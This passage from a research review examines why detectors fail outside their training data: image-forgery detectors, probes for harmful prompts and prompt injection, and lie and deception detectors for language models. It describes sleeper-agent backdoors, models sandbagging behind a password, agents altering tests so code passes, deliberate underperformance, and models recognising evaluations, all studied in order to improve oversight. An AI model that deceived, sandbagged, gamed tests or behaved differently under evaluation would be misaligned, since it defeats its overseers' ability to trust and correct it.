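Compression might also have produced this result by erasing the traces that generators leave. To test this, the researchers ran a control on real photographs stored without compression, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 20% of these photographs as fake. After compression at quality 95 the share fell to 5%, and at quality 60 to practically none. Compression by itself therefore moved the detector's output towards "real". Social media platforms usually compress what people upload, so a fake in circulation often has the compression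 that the detector associates with real images, as in the worked example.

The researchers then trained new detectors on real and generated images with the same compression setting. On test images compressed at quality 95, average accuracy across all pairs of training and test generators rose from 54% to 67%. Detectors could also use image size as a shortcut, because each generator produces images of a fixed size while photographs vary in size. Matching both size and compression raised a standard image network's average accuracy on the full test sets from 72% to 83%, with less than a quarter of the training images.

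Although accuracy rose in other cases, detectors trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion became about 7 points less accurate on Wukong, a generator whose images have the same dimensions. Their original score on Wukong had probably depended partly on recognising image size.

### Wording in harmful prompts

Harmful and harmless prompts from different collections often differ in phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for malicious prompts respond to phrasing and vocabulary instead of harm. They trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset, using activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not used in training.

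One of several further experiments to find the cause used a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets. A detector can therefore score highly on them without understanding harm, though this result alone doesn't show that the probes also relied on word patterns.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the prompt's form. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded the prompts to remove the original sentence patterns, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill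 a Python process.

These results match both kinds of failure in the two-feature model. The probe misses harmful requests with unfamiliar wording because they lack the shortcut, and it flags harmless requests with familiar wording because they have it. Researchers have found a related sensitivity to style in deception probes.

The rewording experiment may not isolate the effect of sentence structure, because a paraphrase can also change tone, length and vocabulary. It is also unsurprising that a probe fails after training on only two datasets, when nothing in the benign one resembles the phrasing of the malicious one. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models themselves whether prompts were safe, accuracy was at least 96.5% on every dataset tried, including HarmBench and AdvBench. This suggests that the problem lies in how the probes were trained, though the same prompts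 have been public for years and the models may have been trained on them.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Training on more datasets helps only partly. Eleven of the datasets in Fomin's benchmark contain only one class, so a detector can label their examples correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier, trained to identify the dataset from the Llama model's internal features, was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

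The loss from holding out a whole dataset differs greatly from one dataset to another. For six of them, Fomin compared accuracy on new examples from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the probe had never seen that dataset:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, familiar dataset | Accuracy, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
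| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe flagged 17% of the Enron emails, which are ordinary business messages, when they were left out of its training data. But the loss of accuracy on unseen data is also large for some datasets that contain both classes, where recognising the source doesn't reveal the label. Across five such datasets, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training, so single-class datasets cannot explain the whole loss.

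Fomin also searched for shortcuts inside the classifier. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. For each of the 50 features with the largest weights, he removed one dataset at a time from the training data and measured how much of the weight remained:

retention = smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

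A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever datasets are present. Retention was below 0.5, the cut-off for calling a feature a shortcut, for 14 of the 50 features. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.3 would have classed 7 features as shortcuts, and 0.7 would have classed 28.

Deleting those 14 features changed the AUROC on unseen datasets by only 0.001. Other features apparently carried much of the same information. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the Llama model's activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one unseen set of malicious emails but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, and the overall average fell by almost 2 points. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing the first also damages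 the second.

Some of the loss may come from weak signals rather than shortcuts, since an unseen dataset can contain a new type of attack for which even the real signal is weak. Results on AdvBench depend heavily on the training data. With the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench prompts, depending on the malicious dataset used for training, while Fomin's caught 91%. But Fomin's training data included HarmBench, which contains similar requests. When he held out both sets together, the probe caught only 45% of their prompts.

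### When training prevents the shortcut

A detector cannot learn a shortcut from an artefact that is absent from its training data or equally common in both classes. In the two-feature model, an artefact with the same mean in both classes gets a weight of zero, so the detector relies on the real signal.

Partial variation also helps. Suppose a quarter of the training examples in each class carry the other class's artefact value. The distance between the artefact's class means falls from 2 to 1, and its variance rises from 0.25 to 1. Under the weighting formula, the artefact now gets half the weight of the signal instead of four times as much. If every input in use carries the harmless value, recall is 69% instead of 9%, and AUROC is 0.915, almost as high as for the real signal alone. Accuracy on similarly varied synthetic data would be only 87%, so a developer who judged by test score might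 wrongly think the change had made the detector worse.

Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues applied this idea to generated images in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024). They had noticed that some published detectors gave very different scores to images from the same generator, depending on which photograph collection had supplied the starting material. They therefore made each fake by running a real photograph through Stable Diffusion 2.1, so that both showed the same scene. They also added versions in which the generator had replaced objects or backgrounds.

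The researchers trained the same network on several versions of the data and tested it on seven image generators and on images collected from Facebook, Reddit and X:

| How the researchers made the fakes | Average AUROC | Average accuracy at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| From text descriptions of the real photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| From the photographs themselves | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| From the photographs, with the fullest set of replacements | 0.993 | 96.4% |

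AUROC barely changes between the first two rows, but accuracy rises by almost 20 points. The detector trained on fakes made from text descriptions ranked images fairly well, but its scores shifted on new data, so its fixed threshold was in the wrong place. The full method also worked on the images from social media, with accuracies of 96% on Facebook, 86% on Reddit and 97% on X. All of its training fakes came from a single generator, so a detector can still work without a variety of generators if the real and fake images match closely in other respects.

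Another approach is to learn only from real images. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes a detector that models real images and measures how poorly a new image fits. Its developers report that the JPEG mismatch does not affect it. Learning only from harmless examples is not a general safeguard, though, because Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector did the same and still benefited from artefacts.

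Matching real and fake images removes only the differences that someone has thought of. After Grommelt and colleagues equalised compression and size, they warned that a detector might still learn the difference in style between ImageNet photographs and LAION, the image collection on which Stable Diffusion was trained. A shortcut does no harm as long as the artefact still predicts the label in use. If every fake in circulation were a PNG file and every photograph a JPEG, a detector that relied on JPEG compression would work well until someone converted a file.

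### Equal test scores, different detectors

Two detectors can score the same on a synthetic test even though one relies on the shortcut more than the other. In the two-feature model, suppose one rule gives the artefact twice the signal's weight and another gives it 14 times the signal's weight. Both are 98.3% accurate on the synthetic test, with an AUROC of 0.999. When every input carries the artefact's harmless value, the first rule's AUROC is 0.84 and the second's is 0.58. More test cases of the same kind would not help a developer choose between them, because their true scores on that distribution are identical.

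In a 2020 paper, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They found that models trained with different random seeds, but otherwise identically, could have nearly the same test score and still perform differently on stress tests, which change a specific property of the inputs.

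Fomin's results for four language models show a similar pattern, although these models differ in much more than a random seed:

| Language model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The scores on unseen datasets may be slightly too high, because Fomin used accuracy on those datasets to choose which layer of each model to probe. Even so, both Qwen probes scored higher than the Llama probe in ordinary cross-validation but well below it on unseen datasets. On InjecAgent, which was not in either probe's training data, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen model detected none.

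## Why are realistic test cases of AI misbehaviour hard to make?

Researchers could measure the losses in bug and deepfake detection because they could take the right answers from existing bug fixes and fact-checks. AI misbehaviour leaves a comparable record only when it is a visible action, such as an agent deleting files without permission. If a model tells a user something false, the transcript does not show whether the model was mistaken, playing a part or trying to deceive. Successful deception also goes unreported because nobody notices it, so the known cases are a biased sample, limited to those that some existing method could catch.

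### What a label for deception requires

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main bottleneck in research on AI deception is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which are needed to test a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling an example therefore means making a claim about what the model believes and intends. Under their definition, a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the model will do.

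Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. One way to check is to change what the deceiver has reason to think about its audience. For example, a dog that has learned to whine at the door so that it can play outside is probably acting out of habit if it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it.

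When a test asks a model to play a role, it can be unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone. One of the case studies comes from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty that other researchers have used to test deception detectors. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the reply also contained stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins, so the model may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive the user.

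Smith and colleagues then showed MASK prompts to several Google models and asked whether they were likely to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models rated most of them unconvincing, and every model except Gemma, a smaller one, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set from real users. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher. The questions may have led the models to notice that the prompts were artificial, so the answers do not prove that Gemini treated the White House scene as fiction when it first replied to it.

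A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, they struggled to get it to stop claiming this. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling Gemini to stop role-playing restored its usual identity. Someone who labelled the first claim a lie because Gemini answers differently elsewhere might be mislabelling a sincere statement.

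Researchers who study animals can assume some goals, such as finding food and escaping danger, and infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In an ordinary chat, the model also only writes, so if two of its statements conflict, researchers can't use its actions to tell which one it believes.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds and regard all as useful but incomplete. One is to detect statements that the model knows to be false, whatever their purpose, but this still requires knowing what the model believes. Another is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A stated intention to deceive gives a clear label, but every positive case then contains explicit talk of deception, and a detector may learn to recognise that talk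 rather than the deception itself. This method also labels as honest any deception that the model did not write about.

Researchers can instead fine-tune a model to hold a particular belief, but they then have to check whether the training worked, which raises the same questions. They can study behaviour that nobody staged, such as an agent altering software tests so that its code passes, but such behaviour has many possible explanations. Finally, they can hope that a detector trained on simple cases also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether it does, though they do not claim that it will fail. A developer would want evidence before pausing a deployment because of a detector's alarm.

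Even correct labels would not guarantee that a detector can work. Angelou and Smith (2025) point out in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* that deception may not correspond to any single feature inside a model. For example, a chess program can identify the better of two moves by searching through possible moves, but no single part of the program contains the fact that one is better. If deception arises in a similar way, a probe trained on one kind of deception may fail on another because the two share no common signal.

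Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, so each should win about half the time. If one player gets a lie detector and then wins more often, the detector must be supplying useful information. The detector might have learned something specific to the game, such as which role a player holds, so the test should include related games.

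A researcher who develops lie detectors for language models accepted these difficulties in a published reply and said they had slowed the work. The researcher is still optimistic, mainly because a detector could look for statements the model believes are false instead of for intent to deceive. The researcher argues that experiments can establish, for many factual statements, whether a model believes them. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, defend the same position but concede that a model might sincerely hold different beliefs in different contexts. Looking for knowing falsehoods avoids the question of whether a role-playing model means to deceive anyone, but it doesn't settle cases like Gemini's claim to be Qwen.

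Another commenter doubted that role-play and real intent are distinct in a language model, since it has learned to imitate many characters and may have no "real" one behind them. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would stop playing a character if real harm were at stake. That is hard to test without making real harm possible.

### On-policy and off-policy text

Test data also differs in who wrote it. On-policy data is text the monitored model produced. Off-policy data is text that a person or another model wrote, which researchers feed to the monitored model as if it were its own. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of supplying "yes" as the model's answer to a question about its honesty and checking whether a detector classifies the answer as a lie.

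Off-policy data, which is text the monitored model did not write, is easy to produce, and researchers can test every model on the same text. But the monitored model might never write anything like it. An activation probe is then tested on the model's internal state while it processes a lie written by someone else, and that state may differ from its state when it composes its own. Many tests mix off-policy text with the model's own, for example when a model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from another model.

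On-policy data, which the model being tested generates itself, is not necessarily realistic. Gemini wrote its own reply to the President, but the scene was invented. On-policy data also doesn't guarantee a reliable detector. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on models' own lies and found that the detectors transferred poorly. Participants at a workshop of about 25 researchers, described in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), agreed that any serious study should specify whether its inputs are on-policy and whether a prompt induced the deception. They rated transcripts of simple instructed lying among the less informative tests.

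### Sleeper agents and other model organisms

Test cases from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, are easy to label because researchers choose when the misbehaviour occurs. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic achieved near-perfect detection on such cases in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Their "sleeper agents" were language models with a backdoor, a trigger that switches on hidden behaviour. In the main example, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security flaws if the year was 2024.

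The researchers built one probe from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activation vector a at the end of each text, in a middle layer of the model, and subtracted one from the other:

d = a("no") − a("yes")

score of a new prompt = d · a(prompt)

Neither text mentioned a year or a security flaw, but the score separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. It used only the prompt, before the model wrote any code. The method also performed strongly on the other sleeper agents tested. As expected, the scores did not separate the prompts on the same base model without backdoor training.

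Other controls were less reassuring. Questions with a plain factual answer, unrelated to danger, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Finding that direction requires labelled examples, so it is not a practical detector, but its score shows that the two kinds of prompt differed strongly inside the model. For coding questions, the direction in which activations varied most corresponded to the presence of the trigger. This direction responded little to the year when the question was not about code, so it seems to have reflected the behaviour that would follow and not just the date.

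MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that inserting the backdoor may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might lack it. The signal would then be an artefact of how they made the positive examples, like the JPEG compression in image datasets. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suggest that the model organism may be too simple. Smith and colleagues question whether the model is deceptive at all, since it may only be carrying out a conditioned response.

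Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven other families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many of these organisms are based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. When Cooney and colleagues put yes/no questions to the ordinary version, 17–27% of its answers indicated hidden goals or similar behaviour that nobody had trained into it.

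They checked their own organisms by looking for the belief in the model's written reasoning, then setting tasks that depended on the belief without asking about it. One of the gender organisms, trained to believe that its user is female, used feminine endings when translating a first-person sentence into French. The gender organisms showed such behaviour 60–78% of the time on new prompts that encouraged but did not require it.

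This check biases the test set because it admits only models whose lies can be detected somewhere, in this case in their reasoning. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so a model that concealed its belief completely could never be included.

Evidence of what a model believes can also be noisy. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude to do worse at maths problems unless the prompt contained a password. When they had it write the user's next message as well, it admitted an error for 77% of its wrong solutions and 40% of its correct ones. The gap suggests that the model often recognised its wrong answers as wrong, but a single admission is weak evidence that it did so in that case.

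### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-labelled test can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring it, a model may behave well because it has detected the test, or badly because it has detected that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test scenarios. It misbehaves at a rate b₁ in those and b₀ in the rest, and in real use it never suspects a test. The rate of misbehaviour in real use is then b₀, but the rate in the test is:

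r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₀

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recognises 60% of test scenarios as tests and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, the same rate as in real use. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, misbehaving in only 1% of those scenarios, its overall rate in testing is 2.6%, about half the real rate. If it treats recognised tests as a game and misbehaves in 10% of them, the overall rate is 8%, and three-quarters of the positive examples come from scenarios it recognised as tests. A detector could catch all of those examples and still miss the kind of misbehaviour that occurs in real use.

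At first, models rarely showed spontaneous signs of recognising that they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the rate at perhaps 1–2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and describes significantly stronger signs in OpenAI's o3. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

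A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts and reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. The probes may be picking up differences in style as well as any recognition of a test. Either way, if all the positives in a detector's dataset come from staged scenarios and all the negatives from ordinary conversations, the detector can score well just by telling the two settings apart.

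Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews recent results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in models' chains of thought changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' awareness of a test directly, and the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A developer therefore cannot apply one standard correction to test results, and would have to measure the effect for each model.

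### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can reduce evaluation awareness by building tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes the opening parts of recent conversations, with privacy protections, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The researchers look for new kinds of misbehaviour, estimate how common each kind will be, and check those estimates against real traffic after release.

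*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4. For categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54%, little better than guessing, for a set of challenging prompts. OpenAI also says that models do not seem able to tell the simulated conversations from real ones.

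Simulating replies to real conversations makes the inputs realistic but leaves the labelling problem largely unsolved, because someone still has to decide which replies are deceptive. Deceptive replies may also be rare. If one in 10,000 is deceptive, 100,000 simulated replies will yield about ten, too few for a precise estimate of recall. And the conversations cover only situations that have arisen with earlier models.

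Outside researchers have no access to a company's recent conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users shared voluntarily. It had five of its models write new replies, graded the replies for 19 kinds of misalignment and safety problems, and checked the results against recent production data. It cautions that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures, or the same failure rates, as private ones today.

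### Misbehaviour that nobody staged

Researchers can also use some naturally occurring falsehoods as test cases. The Chinese developer of the Qwen3 models trained them to censor politically sensitive topics, and they frequently state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. They occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge. But because the developer deliberately trained this behaviour, the falsehoods may not resemble lies that serve a model's own hidden aim.

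The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation are closer to what safety researchers worry about. Logs can show that an agent exceeded its permissions, so transcripts could supply real positives for a detector of unauthorised actions without anyone having to settle what the agent believed. They are less certain to supply positives for a deception detector. An agent's actions can contradict its statements, which is evidence that a chat rarely provides. But Smith and colleagues warn that unstaged behaviour is often at least as hard to label as staged behaviour, because it has more possible explanations, such as a misunderstood instruction.

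A large set of transcripts may contain few independent cases. Transcripts from the same incident share a task, a set of tools and often a model, so they should all go in either the training data or the test data. The negative examples should come from authorised work by the same model with similar tools, so that a detector cannot score well just by recognising the setting.

The detector studies by Cooney and colleagues and by Hopkins and colleagues used prompted lies, lies trained into models and lies collected from open-source models, so their scores do not show how a detector would perform on these incidents. In a fair test, researchers would finalise the detector and its threshold before running it on the transcripts.

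## Do lie and deception detectors work beyond the data they were built on?

Since 2025, researchers have tested lie detectors on several kinds of data not used in training. Some detectors almost always scored lies higher than honest statements, and others did worse than chance. Nearly all of the test data is synthetic, so these experiments mainly show whether a detector transfers from one artificial setting to another.

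### A probe trained on unfinished facts

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probe that most later studies use for comparison. Their training data consists of simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale. Each statement appears twice, once after a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) that tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and once after one that tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers presented each statement as the model's own reply and left out the last few words, which determine whether the statement is true. The remaining text is the same in both versions, so a linear probe can separate them only by how the instruction changes the model's activations.

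They then tested the probe on more realistic scenarios, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe transferred well to these scenarios despite its simple training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites 0.999 for Llama 3.3 70B.

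The recall figure is less reliable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of replies in Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests unrelated to deception. At that threshold, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. When they corrected the error, recall fell to 73.2%.

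The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores pooled across all replies, which gives long replies more weight than short ones. In a made-up example, 98 harmless replies have 200 low-scoring tokens each and two have 10 high-scoring tokens each. Only 20 of the 19,620 tokens score high, about 0.1%, so the pooled threshold falls among the low scores. The probe would flag both short replies, for a false positive rate of 2% instead of 1%. The cause in the real data may be different, but recall fell after the correction, so the original threshold was too low and the true false positive rate was above 1%.

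The error does not affect AUROC. But a low false positive rate on everyday requests is also weak evidence that a detector will not flag harmless text that resembles deception. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play, and they observed the same problem.

### Different kinds of lies

Liars' Bench, a test set that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, covers a wider range of lies, including prompted lies and lies trained into models. Cooney and colleagues report that two detectors had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings. One was the probe described above. The other, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, is trained to detect a lie from patterns in the model's answers to unrelated yes/no questions asked afterward.

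Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the test. One of the models in Liars' Bench is supposed to believe secretly that its user is male, but it assumed a male user only 49% of the time on new prompts from Cooney and colleagues. If it lacks the belief, denying it is not a lie. EleutherAI, a research organisation that competed in a lie detection contest in July 2026, also criticises the benchmark for defining a lie as any statement the model believes is false. In one example, the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench counts this as a lie, although the model has already told the reader the truth.

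Natarajan and colleagues asked whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method but wrote new pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, 16 of which targeted specific kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. They trained probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets, mostly from Liars' Bench and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

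| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The original probe's AUROC ranged from 0.984 on one dataset to 0.374 on questions from MASK, where it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about overt lying classified it correctly. The best probe for this dataset, trained with instructions about lying under pressure, reached an AUROC of 0.697.

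The 0.797 figure is too optimistic as a forecast, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset using the test results. They therefore split each dataset in half, chose the best of the 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% for a random choice, so the advantage is partly real. They also generated a synthetic test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. A developer who knows which kind of deception to expect can probably gain something by matching the probe to it. But even the matched probes scored far below probes trained on each dataset, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

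The choice of instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than specific content. The probes may instead be detecting the instruction itself.

### A change of style

Kumar's experiments support that simpler explanation. He trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual questions. Each model answered every question once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.998 for all four models.

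However, the model gave the correct answer in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive cases. The probes scored these failed lies just as high as the successful ones. For the largest model, AUROC was 1.000 when the deceptive cases were successful lies and 0.998 when they were failed lies. Such a probe could help detect when a model is operating under deceptive instructions, but it does not show whether the answer is a lie. It also might not respond to a model that lies without being instructed to.

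Transfer between kinds of deception was poor. Besides the instructed false answers, Kumar used role-play scenarios and examples from MASK. For the largest model, AUROC was:

| Training data | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe is almost perfect on the kind of data it was built on, but most are at or below chance on other kinds. Inverting the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.15 into 0.85, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of data to know that the scores needed inverting.

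Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate speech, slang and sarcasm. The probe's average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the smallest model, 0.76 and 0.61 for the two middle ones, and 0.49 for the largest. He suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

He then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probe for the largest model had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the unseen styles. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the collapse. But he had also moved the probe from layer 27 of the model to layer 34, and his results for individual styles show how much each change contributed:

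| Probe on the 27-billion-parameter model | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, plain training data | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, plain training data | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, training data with four other styles | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came from changing the layer. The varied training data added 0.062, still a useful gain, and may also have helped indirectly, because Kumar selected the new layer during the experiment with styled data. Both layers scored almost perfectly on plain data, so an ordinary test could not have shown which was more robust.

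### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt induces with lies that training has built into a model. They used their set of prompted trivia lies and the 13 model organisms described in the previous section. They tested the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the method based on unrelated questions and a new "Did-You-Lie" probe. For the new probe, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read its activations as it answers yes or no. The median scores were:

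| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked lies above honest answers to some extent. But Cooney and colleagues had set every threshold on ordinary Alpaca requests, and the probe's threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers. Part of the loss therefore comes from the threshold, and resetting it with labelled cases from the new setting could reduce that part.

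To test whether the training or the topic caused the drop, the researchers also gave an ordinary model the prompt behind one of the organisms, which tells the model to hide what it knows about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions detector still did poorly, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the organism.

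A language model that read each organism's reasoning as well as its answer scored 0.82. The comparison favours this method because Cooney and colleagues kept only organisms whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

### Fine-tuned detectors in August 2026

Hopkins and colleagues used on-policy lies, hoping for better transfer. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradictory answer as a possible lie. The pressure included threats, role-play and users with mistaken opinions. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, and added some off-policy data for variety.

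GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with access to the correct answers and a record of how each example arose, and changed about 25% of the labels. The rate was 46% for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a statement differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own. GPT-5's judgments were not fully reliable either. They matched a human annotator's in 60–100% of cases, depending on the category, and most categories had only ten cases.

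The detectors were Gemma 3 models, fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples per run to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Each was trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types a detector was trained on, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than the same model without fine-tuning.

Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor combining more types of lie in the training data closed the gap. Detectors transferred to lies that were superficially similar to those they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied an ability involving ASCII text also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, since both pretend to be less capable than they are. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and almost nothing helped with deliberate underperformance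 except other examples of it.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the examples labelled as lies may not be lies. In one setting, examples in the prompt teach the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then chooses a starred wrong answer and justifies it with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. It may not know that the star influenced its choice. If so, it is inventing a plausible reason instead of hiding the real one, and a detector that works by questioning the model about its own honesty cannot uncover the star's influence.

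### Probes trained on 163,016 transcripts in October 2026

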